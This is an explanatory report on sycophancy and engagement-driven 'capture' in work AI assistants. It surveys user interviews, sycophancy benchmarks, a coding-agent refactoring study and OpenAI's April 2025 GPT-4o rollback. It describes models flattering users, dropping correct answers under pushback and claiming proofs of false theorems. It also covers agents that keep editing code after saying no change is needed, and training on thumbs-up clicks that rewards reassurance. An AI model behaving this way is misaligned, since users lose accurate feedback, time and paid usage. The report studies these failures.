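# Sycophancy and capture in AI assistants used for work

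## What users worry about, and the terms needed to examine it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, draft documents, analyse data and write software in response to requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from a large amount of existing text. Many people now depend on an assistant for paid work. Some suspect that its makers have tuned it to please them, keep them typing or increase their usage, even when that makes their work worse.

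That worry has three parts. The first is flattery. A product manager asks for criticism of a launch plan, and the assistant praises the plan's clarity but doesn't mention that the budget has no money for shipping. The second is distraction. A paralegal asks for the notice period in a contract and gets it, along with offers to compare it with industry norms, draft a letter and explain the history of the clause, and loses half an hour to them. The third is that the assistant uses up the user's paid allowance. A developer asks a coding agent (an assistant that edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a software task) to correct one misspelt label. The agent reads the whole project, rewrites two files that already worked and produces a long report, which uses up the developer's allowance for the day by lunch.

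Flattery and waste need separate evidence because either can occur without the other. For example, a wasteful agent can still be blunt with the user.

### Capture

Capture means that an assistant's behaviour serves an aim other than the user's task, such as approval scores, time spent using it, or the revenue of the provider or an advertiser. It can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a company cannot measure whether an answer helped, so it trains the assistant to earn thumbs-up clicks instead. If people click more often on answers that compliment them, the assistant will learn to give more compliments, even though no engineer asked for them and nobody at the company would defend them.

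OpenAI's published policy allows for this possibility. The company sets out the behaviour it intends in a public document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. The same text concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, so a stated commitment is weak evidence of what a product does, even though it is good evidence of what the company wants. Such a conflict had already occurred with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which was excessively sycophantic even though, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out, the Spec prohibited sycophancy.

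Intent is also hard to study because researchers can seldom observe it. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, with no assumptions about motives. The same approach makes sense for capture in general.

A person may keep using an assistant for reasons other than capture. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, proposes judging reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Relying on an assistant for a piece of code is fine if the person has no wish to learn how to write it, but less so if they have said they want to improve their own skills. A similar test for follow-up remarks is whether they serve the user's task. If the paralegal's contract contains two conflicting notice periods, a sentence about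 the conflict does. An engagement hook, by contrast, is wording that prolongs a conversation or invites the user to return beyond what their request needs.

### Sycophancy, politeness and deserved agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the facts or the merits of the case do not warrant it.

An analyst at a furniture company sees that quarterly sales rose 10%, from $2.0 million to $2.2 million. She forecasts another 10% rise next quarter, to $2.42 million. She pastes the spreadsheet into an assistant and asks, "This looks solid, right?" But $150,000 of last quarter's sales came from a hotel that was refitting its rooms and will not order again, and the spreadsheet marks that order as a single purchase. Without the hotel, sales were $2.05 million, growth was 2.5%, and the same method gives a forecast of about $2.1 million.

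If the assistant replies that the forecast is solid, that is inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that needs correction or qualification. A reply that compliments the clear layout and then explains the problem with the hotel is merely polite. If there had been no hotel, "yes, this is solid" would have been deserved agreement. Since the same words can be either kind of agreement, identifying sycophancy requires checking the spreadsheet as well as the reply.

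*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy by three conditions, all of which must hold. First, the user expresses or implies a belief, preference or self-image ("this looks solid"), which serves as a cue. Second, the reply shifts towards that cue. Third, the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed correction, leaving a premise unexamined or overstating certainty. A friendly tone alone does not meet the second condition. If the analyst produces a signed contract for a repeat order and the assistant revises its view, the third condition is not met, because the assistant should change its view when given new evidence.

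Under this rule, a reply can be sycophantic without making a false statement. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and says the introduction to a paper is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply acknowledges the draft's strengths and suggests checking whether it anticipates reviewers' concerns. The other agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious and advises against spending much time on revision. Li and colleagues class the second reply as sycophantic. Nobody can prove it wrong on the spot, but it has no grounds for being so confident about an open question.

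People can apply the rule with some consistency. In a pilot, three annotators judged 48 items, and Li and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement was 0.67 on the final verdict and lowest, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue at all. These results are a usable start, but the sample was small and many cases remain borderline.

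Specialists also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Some 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The group's average ratings were very stable, but individual experts' ratings agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.18 where 1 is perfect. The researchers gave their highest average rating to switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. When two studies report different rates of "sycophancy", it therefore helps to check first whether they counted the same behaviour.

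### Giving way and saving face

Suppose the assistant correctly objects to the forecast, pointing out the hotel order, and the analyst answers, "I've done these forecasts for ten years. The growth is real." She has cited her experience but given no new facts. If the assistant now drops its objection, it shows regressive sycophancy, which means giving up a correct answer under user pressure. Progressive sycophancy means giving up a wrong answer for a correct one under user pressure, as when the assistant approves a forecast, the analyst objects that it looks too high, and the assistant then agrees. Both terms come from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), a test that challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions.

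The progressive case is called sycophancy even though the user ends up with the right number, because the assistant may have responded to the user's pressure rather than the argument, and might have switched from a right number to a wrong one just as readily. One exchange cannot show which it responded to. *FIGS* (2026) objects that SycEval's overall rate counts a valid correction against a model just as it counts a capitulation, although SycEval also reports the two separately. Specialists also use the term inconsistently. Ye and colleagues describe progressive sycophancy as agreement with an incorrect rebuttal, which is not how SycEval scores it.

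For someone at work, the more useful measure is probably an assistant's ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones, which Sinha's *SycoBench-600* calls correction selectivity. An assistant that never changed its answer would score zero on regressive sycophancy, but it would be frustrating to work with because it would also reject correct suggestions.

All of this assumes a right answer, which much office conversation lacks. Social sycophancy, which can occur even when no fact is at stake, means protecting the user's self-image by validating them, avoiding direct guidance or accepting their framing. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases the idea on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. Face has a positive side, the wish for approval, and a negative side, the wish to be free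 from imposition. An assistant can over-protect the first by affirming people when they are misguided, and the second by withholding a challenge they need.

Suppose the analyst writes, "My manager keeps picking holes in my forecasts. How do I get her to trust me?" A socially sycophantic reply calls the analyst's frustration understandable, tentatively suggests a few things to consider, and gives tips for projecting confidence. It never raises the possibility that the manager has found real problems in the forecasts. A candid colleague would probably ask what the manager had objected to.

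Because there is no correct answer to score against, Cheng and colleagues compare models' replies with those of people who answered the same requests for advice, without treating the human replies as the truth. Their approach depends on graders who can tell tact from evasion. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that AI graders sometimes marked a reply as validating the person who asked for advice when its sympathy was for somebody else in the story. Its revised instructions label a reply indirect if it offers advice as an optional suggestion, but not merely because it is warm. Li and colleagues would go further and not call face-saving sycophancy if it doesn't reduce the accuracy or scrutiny the user receives.

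The opposite fault, over-correction, is needless criticism, hedging or disagreement that results from efforts to reduce sycophancy. An assistant that invents a flaw in a sound forecast to avoid seeming sycophantic wastes the analyst's time just as flattery would.

### How an assistant is made, and where approval can enter

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the training sequence that most developers follow. First, in pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general collection. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on example prompts paired with written answers.

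Preference training comes next, and moves the model towards answers that people, or a model of their choices, rated higher. One version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a person would choose, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly from people's choices between pairs of answers. Some developers add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program tests whether the sum is right or the code runs, and the result is the reward.

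A model can learn to seek users' approval at several stages of training. Pre-training text is full of people agreeing with and complimenting one another. The written answers used for fine-tuning carry the habits of the people or models that wrote them. Preference training is the most direct route because it measures how much a person likes an answer.

In the forecast example, a rater sees two replies, one that calls the work solid and one that says the hotel inflates the growth rate. A rater who does not open the spreadsheet can judge them by little except tone. If raters pick the reassuring reply 60 times in 100, the reward model learns to score reassurance modestly higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards the higher score on every question, so it may end up reassuring people far more than 60% of the time. Clicks from the public can have the same effect once a company uses them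 in training, and so could session length if a company chose to reward it.

Flattery helps an assistant least on tasks that can be checked automatically, because a compliment doesn't change the test result. Most office work has no such test. Researchers disagree about which stage of training contributes most to sycophancy, and Yang and colleagues present evidence against the common view that it is preference training.

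### Tokens, bills and limits

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that are often part of a word, and providers measure usage in them. In English, a token averages roughly three-quarters of a word. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts Anthropic's document about Claude's character at over 35,000 tokens, which would be about 26,000 words.

Both input and output tokens count. Input tokens include the user's question, any attached files and usually the whole conversation so far, which the software sends to the model again at each turn. Output tokens include the visible answer and, in many systems, reasoning that the model writes first.

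Businesses and developers who connect their own software to a model usually pay per token, with a higher price for output. Suppose a provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A question about a 35,000-token document with a 1,000-token answer costs about 12 cents, of which 10.5 cents is for input and 1.5 cents is for output. Ten such questions in one conversation cost at least $1.20, because the document is part of the input each time, unless the provider discounts repeated text. A coding agent may take dozens of steps on a single request, and each step has its own input, so unnecessary steps can cost more than a very wordy answer.

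Most individuals pay differently, through a subscription with a fixed fee and a usage limit, which is the amount they can use in a period before they must wait or pay more. Anthropic, for example, offers individuals Free, Pro and Max plans for Claude, separate from commercial products such as its programming interface. A bloated answer then uses up the user's time and allowance, and they may not notice the loss until they reach the limit.

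Pricing also affects whether the provider gains from unnecessary text. A provider that bills per token earns revenue from every unnecessary paragraph, while one that charges a flat fee has to pay for the computing that produces it. A flat-fee provider may still gain if subscribers who keep hitting their limit buy a more expensive plan. These incentives make the suspicion reasonable, but they do not establish that any provider has acted on them.

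### How common the worry is

The largest body of testimony comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that the company had already tested on 1,250 professionals, asked a fixed list of questions and followed up on the answers. Other Claude-based software sorted the answers into categories.

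The interviewer asked respondents whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. Respondents voiced 2.3 distinct concerns on average, and one answer could fall into several categories. Sycophancy, which the study describes as AI being too agreeable and encouraging delusions instead of pushing back, concerned 10.8% of respondents. One American, who felt that Claude had confirmed a distorted view of family problems, said, "Claude should have been more critical of me." Slightly more respondents, 11.7%, complained of the opposite, that AI is too restricted or timid.

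Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, but it overlaps only partly with flattery. For example, a Brazilian employee in this group described taking photographs to convince an AI of its mistake because it would not accept correction.

The closest category to distraction is wellbeing and dependency, at 11.2%, but it covers loneliness and a preference for AI companions as well as compulsive use. In a separate count more relevant to work, about 18% of respondents described illusory productivity, such as time lost to checking AI output or workloads that grew to fill the time saved, and nearly all of them spoke from experience. Half of all respondents mentioned time savings as a benefit. No published category covers cost or usage limits, so the study has no figure for the third part of the worry.

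Decision-making was the only area where complaints outnumbered praise. Across whole interviews, 22% of people valued AI's help with decisions, and 37% said its unreliability got in the way. (The 37% is higher than the 26.7% because it counts remarks made anywhere in the interview.) Most people in both groups had firsthand experience of what they described (88% of those who praised the help and 79% of those who complained). Anthropic found that nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability themselves, and lawyers also reported the highest rates of actual benefit.

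These people all used one company's product, found it useful enough to keep using, and chose to be interviewed. They spoke about AI in general, but they do not represent users of other assistants, let alone the public. In Anthropic's research on the American public, only 15% said they trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. The interviewer asked about hopes before fears, which may have influenced the answers. The interviewer was also an AI, made by the company whose product many respondents were discussing. Some people may be franker with a machine and others more guarded, but nobody has repeated the interviews with human interviewers to find out.

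The share of people who fear something also doesn't measure how often it happens. For flattery, it could be far too low or far too high, because people don't complain about flattery that works on them, while people who have read about flattering chatbots may worry without ever having encountered one. Anthropic separated what people had experienced from what they expected for unreliability and four other harms, but published no such split for sycophancy.

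## Benchmark tests of how often models give way to users

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers apply in the same way to several models. For measuring sycophancy, it has a big advantage over asking users, because the tester knows beforehand which answer is right or which premise is false and can count flattery that a real user would never notice. The drawback is that a script or another model applies the pressure instead of a real user, and nobody's budget depends on the outcome. Developers also test their own models and have an interest in the scores, but university researchers built the best-known public tests.

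### Challenging an answer

In SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025), a tester asks a model an ordinary question, and a second model grades the answer. The tester then objects to the answer, and the second model grades the reply. Any change of answer is classed as regressive (right to wrong) or progressive (wrong to right).

The objections come in four strengths, each adding to the one before. In the weakest, the user tells the model that it is wrong and asks whether it is sure. The second adds a claim of professional expertise, the third adds invented reasoning for a different answer, and the strongest adds a fake citation. Fanous and colleagues presented some objections after the model's answer and others together with the question.

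SycEval challenged the answers that GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematics problems and medical questions. Developers have since replaced all three models. The models changed their answers in 58% of challenges, but about three-quarters of those changes were from wrong to right. These "progressive" changes occurred in 43.5% of challenges, and "regressive" changes, from right to wrong, occurred in 14.7%. Yang and colleagues, who repeated SycEval's procedure in 2026, count only the regressive changes.

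Even the 14.7% needs care. It is a share of all challenges, including challenges to answers that were already wrong and had nothing to lose. An invented example shows how much this matters. A model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The tester challenges every answer once. The model abandons 24 of its 80 correct answers and corrects 10 of its 20 wrong ones. A researcher could then report any of these rates:

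| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned, out of all questions | 24 ÷ 100 | 24% |
| Correct answers abandoned, out of correct answers | 24 ÷ 80 | 30% |
| All changes of answer, out of all questions | 34 ÷ 100 | 34% |

The 30% is the useful number for someone who wants to know whether a correct answer will survive a sceptical question. The choice of denominator can also distort comparisons between models. A weaker model that gets only 40 questions right and abandons 12 of those answers gives up correct answers at the same 30% rate. As a share of all questions, however, its score is 12%, half that of the first model, so it looks firmer only because it had fewer correct answers to give up.

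### Pressure over several turns

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, introduced SYCON Bench, which presses a model repeatedly over five turns, as a colleague who disagrees usually would. It has 500 opening prompts, and they ran it on 17 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several sizes of the open models Llama and Qwen.

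The prompts fall into three groups. In 100 debates, the model receives a position to defend, and the user replies four times with the same statement of disagreement, giving no argument. Another 200 prompts are based on a stereotype, which the user then defends with personal experience, the agreement of others, supposed evidence and finally a claim about innate traits. The last 200 are questions that contain a mistaken assumption. If the model corrects it, the user expresses doubt, repeats the false claim more confidently, offers an anecdote and then expresses disbelief.

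GPT-4o judged every reply, and two measures summarise the result. Turn of Flip is roughly the number of turns, up to five, that a model held the expected position. Number of Flip is how often it switched sides.

In the debates, the best models rarely gave way. OpenAI's o3-mini held its position for 4.97 turns on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 4.47. The smallest Qwen chat model lasted 0.83 turns and switched sides 2.63 times. But these models had instructions to defend their position, so a high score partly reflects obedience.

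Models did much worse when the mistake was an assumption buried in the user's request. DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 3.21 turns, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both averaged 2.92. This is probably the more relevant test for office work, because people usually build a mistake into a request without noticing it. For example, an analyst who has overlooked a one-off order will ask for a paragraph explaining why underlying growth was 10%, rather than ask whether it was.

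A model might also accept a false assumption out of ignorance rather than sycophancy. To check, Hong and colleagues took the cases in which models had failed to correct an assumption and asked the models directly whether the assumption was true or false. Depending on the model, 51% to 75% of the answers were correct. Hong and colleagues conclude that most of the failures were sycophantic. The upper end of that range supports this conclusion, but guessing would produce about 50%, so the lowest scores are weak evidence for it. Buried assumptions were also harder to score than debates, with GPT-4o's judgements matching a human's 81% of the time, compared with 98% for debates.

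### Advice without a right answer

ELEPHANT is the test that Cheng and colleagues built to measure social sycophancy. Its main material is 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply that a person had written. The researchers collected answers to the same requests from eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used GPT-4o to label the human and machine replies by the same rules. The first version, from May 2025, gave these averages:

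| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect or hedged language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection, not action | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

The gap between the columns is more informative than the models' rates alone. People also accepted the framing of most requests, presumably because there was often nothing wrong with it. A rate of 90% therefore does not mean that 90% of replies were at fault. The people were answering strangers' questions about relationships, loneliness and identity. A manager giving feedback to a colleague might reasonably be gentler than they were.

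Cheng and colleagues compared models' judgments with those on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the writer. On average, the models cleared the writer in 42% of them, though individual models ranged from 18% to 65%. In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top comment blamed the writer because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable. A later comparison of 11 models with human advisers also found the models more affirming than the humans.

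The current version of ELEPHANT adds a test that needs no human baseline. The tester presents the same dispute twice, once from each side, and checks whether the model sides with the asker both times. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) identifies this behaviour as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, since no consistent moral view could favour both parties. The paper's main finding is that social sycophancy varies with how people access a model, so a benchmark score may not apply to every product built on that model.

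Models released in 2026 still differ widely. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared models' replies to people describing conflicts, using other AI models as raters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently had the lowest sycophancy scores, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored moderate to high. Conflicts at work tended to draw less sycophantic replies than personal ones. This is mildly reassuring for office users, although the scale measures how sycophantic a reply appears to the raters, not whether its advice was bad.

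### Proving false theorems

The task given to an assistant can also contain a mistake. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested this with mathematics, where whether a statement is false is beyond dispute. They collected problems from 2025 competitions and used GPT-5-mini to turn each one into a plausible but false theorem. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the theorems and discarded the poor ones, leaving 504. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asks for a proof of the false claim that the difference is 40.

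The model receives the false theorem and a request to prove it. Ideally, it disproves the statement and recovers the original theorem. It may instead point out the error without recovering the original theorem, or prove the original theorem without mentioning the error. Only a response that claims to prove the false statement counts as sycophantic. GPT-5-mini sorted the responses, with three runs voting on each, and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

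Of the ten models, GPT-5 had the lowest sycophancy rate, at 29.0%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was second lowest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was third at 37.5%, and Grok 4's rate was 43.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, at 70.2%. It solved 48.4% of the original problems, the third-best score, so weak mathematical ability does not explain its sycophancy.

Ability matters in general, though. GPT-5 "proved" the false version of 21.5% of the proof problems it could solve in their original form, and 47.7% of those it could not. The overall rate of 29% therefore mixes deference with failure to spot the error, and the 21.5% is probably closer to what most people mean by sycophancy.

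In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model itself appeared to have proposed the false theorem, and sycophancy rates rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. BrokenMath may therefore partly measure a general failure to doubt statements already in the conversation, whoever made them.

Telling models to check that a problem was valid before solving it lowered DeepSeek's rate by 34.1 points to 36.1%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate without the instruction. But most of the improvement across models came from silent corrections, which the scoring treats as successes. At work they would be only partly successful. If an analyst asks for a memo defending 10% growth and gets one that defends 2.5% without mentioning the change, the memo is right, but she may miss the change and repeat the 10% in her next meeting.

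Greater mathematical skill has not removed the problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same two research institutes, describes a successor test with 87 false statements based on research papers from February to April 2026. By then GPT-5.5 could score 98% on that year's USA Math Olympiad, but models still frequently claimed to have proved false statements.

### Coding agents that keep editing

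In all of the tests above, the harm is limited to a misleading reply, but a coding agent changes files that somebody has to review and maintain. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark closest to daily work, examined whether such agents keep making changes merely because a user keeps asking.

The researchers chose refactoring, which means reorganising code to make it clearer or easier to maintain without changing what it does. Refactoring has no natural end, so the agent must judge when further edits have stopped helping. The researchers gave the agent 60 Java programs that were already in good shape. Fifty were reference solutions, 13 to 229 lines long, to standard problems such as sorting. The other ten were highly graded student assignments of roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines.

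The study tested two agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8). Another AI model played an inexperienced developer who asked for more refactoring ten times in a row. Its instructions were not to say what to change, where, how or why. The study covered 3,000 turns, ten for each of the five tested models on each of 60 programs.

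Jiang and colleagues ran standard code-analysis software after every turn to judge when edits had become needless. Complexity and other warning signs fell sharply after the first turn and then levelled off, while the programs' parts kept growing more dependent on one another, which makes code harder to change. A sensible agent would therefore decline at once or stop after one round of edits, and the study treats further editing as over-compliance. This is a judgement about the overall pattern, so a few of the later edits may have made code more readable in ways the software does not detect.

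Every model went well past that point on average. Agents left the code alone in only 454 of the 3,000 turns, or 15%. The results for the 50 short programs were:

| Model | Average turn of first stop | Code changed before first stop, relative to the original program | Share of "no change needed" replies that came with an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 times | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 times | 36% |
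| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 times | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 times | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (never stopped) | 31.0 times | 16% |

The Claude models paused sooner but later resumed making changes. After its first pause, Opus changed code amounting to another 6.7 times the length of the original program as the requests continued, compared with 1.4 times for Sonnet and 0.4 times for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 never paused, so it has no comparable figure. Which model looks most restrained therefore depends on whether one measures how soon it first refused or how much it changed afterward.

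Multiples like these are also partly due to the small size of the programs, since a few rewrites of a 20-line file quickly add up. On the student assignments, the models changed lines equal to between 0.47 and 0.88 times the original length before first stopping. Someone would still have to review several hundred changed lines, most of which brought little improvement.

Agents undid some of their own work. For each short program, GPT-5.4 deleted an average of 13 classes, methods or similar elements that it had added earlier. The programs also tended to grow. Opus added about 42 such elements per short program and deleted fewer than seven. When agents declined, they usually did it well. They refused explicitly in 83% of those turns and asked the user for a concrete goal in 61%.

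The last column of the table, which measures how often the agent contradicted itself, is the least reliable. It reached 72% for Opus on the student assignments, which would be alarming if accurate. But a keyword detector identified the "no change needed" replies, and it would also flag a harmless one such as "the parser is already clean, so I only tidied the tests". About 170 of the roughly 600 replies it flagged came with an edit. Jiang and colleagues count all of these as false alarms when they report the detector's precision and as contradictions when they calculate the rate, though presumably the 170 include some of each.

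The editing does not depend on the detector, and it persisted when the researchers varied the set-up. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason did not stop the editing and led to more undoing and redoing. Requests written in the style of an expert developer, with specific directions, increased the amount of code changed before the first stop. In large open-source projects such as Elasticsearch, the edits were a smaller share of the code, but a single turn could still alter thousands of lines.

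It is debatable whether this behavior counts as sycophancy. A person who asks ten times for more refactoring may want it, and an agent that follows an explicit request is not obviously flattering anyone. Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated user as a worst case. They also did not check whether the programs still worked afterwards, so they showed that the agents created extra code and extra review, but not new bugs. The best-supported conclusion is that these agents were poor at telling a user the job was finished.

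### Testing the tests

These benchmarks use the word "sycophancy" for different behaviors. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy in a May 2026 paper. Forty-four covered models that openly accept a user's factual error. Only one covered models that quietly lower their standards or defer to a user's supposed competence, which is arguably a common danger when people ask for feedback on their work.

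Rankings can therefore reverse between benchmarks. SycEval ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, and ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. The comparison is not exact, because SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Still, Ye and colleagues' explanation is plausible. SycEval measures retreat under factual challenge, while ELEPHANT measures validation and indirectness, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. They also cite GPT-5, which remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT when giving advice, although OpenAI had reported changes to reduce its sycophancy. Even within BrokenMath, models' results on problems with a single final answer only weakly predicted their results on proofs.

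Small changes in what the user writes can also change a model's score. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) took situations from ELEPHANT and presented each in eight wordings. One was neutral. Others made the user sound confident, unsure or distressed, claimed that other people agreed, or asked for reassurance. One suggested another way of seeing the situation, and one requested an independent judgement. The facts stayed the same, so a consistent model should have reached the same verdict each time.

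The study's sensitivity score is the share of pairs of wordings that receive different verdicts. Eight wordings make 28 pairs. If one wording receives a different verdict from the other seven, the score is 7 ÷ 28, or 0.25. Llama-3.2-3B, one of nine open models tested, averaged 0.234 on statements that contained an unsupported assumption, which is about what one changed verdict per statement would produce.

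In a check on part of the material, asking for reassurance raised the models' agreement with unsupported assumptions by 22 points and the share of blameworthy Reddit writers they cleared by 15 points. Rephrasing the request for reassurance gave similar results. Signs of distress had little effect on agreement with unsupported assumptions but raised the share of writers cleared by about 5 points. Since real users often ask for reassurance, Huang and colleagues argue that a benchmark with only neutral wording may underestimate the problem. They tested only single exchanges with models of up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), none of them a leading commercial assistant.

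Researchers have inspected SycEval more closely than the other benchmarks. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (September 2026), Gupta, Jindal and colleagues audited the scripts that produce its objections and found two confounds, meaning features that changed along with the one under study or affected the score unnoticed. SycEval had reported that models changed their answers more often when the objection came with the question (61.75% on mathematics) than when it followed the model's answer (56.52%). Fanous and colleagues attributed this difference to timing.

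However, the scripts also differed in content at the two weaker strengths. An objection made with the question named a specific alternative answer, while one made afterwards only suggested that the model was wrong. Gupta and colleagues wrote a later objection that also named an answer and tested it on three small open models. They sampled 20 replies per question in each condition and recorded how often the final answer matched the one the user had asserted.

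Models agreed with an objection more often when it named a specific answer, by 14 to 50 points depending on the model and the test. When objections made before and after the model's answer both named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B answering open questions in SycEval's own format, the original comparison showed 12 points more agreement when the objection came first, while the corrected comparison showed 14 points less. This suggests that in everyday use, "I think it's $2.42 million" sways an assistant more than "are you sure?"

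The second confound is an instruction to answer concisely, which SycEval attaches to each objection to make grading easier. When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction into the opening question, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers fell from 54.7% to 42.8%. Qwen3-4B's overall agreement did not measurably change. A formatting detail can therefore change the gap between two models, even though it has nothing to do with how either responds to disagreement. The audit did not include the commercial models that SycEval had tested, so it does not show how far their published scores would shift.

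In the audit, the models still gave way at every strength of rebuttal. In SycEval's format, Llama-3.1-8B adopted the user's answer in 59% of replies to the simplest objections, 62% when the user claimed expertise, 78% when the user added invented reasoning and 83% when the user also added a fake citation. The largest increase, from 62% to 78%, occurs where the scripts begin to name an answer in every case, so more persuasive arguments do not explain all of the rise. The model abandoned a correct answer in 33% of all replies at the weakest strength and 42% at the strongest. These rates would be higher as a share of the answers that were initially correct.

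## Sycophancy observed in deployed assistants

Evidence about deployed assistants is closer to what users worry about than a benchmark is, because the pressure on the assistant comes from people who want something. It is harder to score, because usually nobody has worked out the right answer beforehand. Most of it comes from the companies that sell the assistants, since they have the conversation records.

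### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of a deployed assistant becoming more sycophantic followed an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Its staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night, to limit the damage, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

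OpenAI published two explanations within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account published on 2 May 2025, reports that the updated model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. For someone drafting an angry reply to a client, this encouragement is probably more harmful than flattery.

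The longer account explains that OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, each of which scores the model's answers. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and attempts to make better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI individually, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

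A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid review of a sales forecast at 0.8 and a reassuring one at 0.6, while the click signal scores the candid review at 0.5 and the reassuring one at 0.9.

| Weight of clicks in the total | Candid review | Reassuring review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once clicks count for more than a third of the total, training favours reassurance, even if nobody lowers the value of candour.

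OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing one. But neither of its accounts describes retraining the model without the click signal, which would have shown how much the clicks contributed. The short notice presents clicks as a routine part of training that received too much emphasis, while the longer account describes them as a signal added in this update. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally.

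The update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But none of the checks measured sycophancy specifically. The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem because it relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which mostly measure whether people like the answers, and a model that has learned to please people will do well on those measures.

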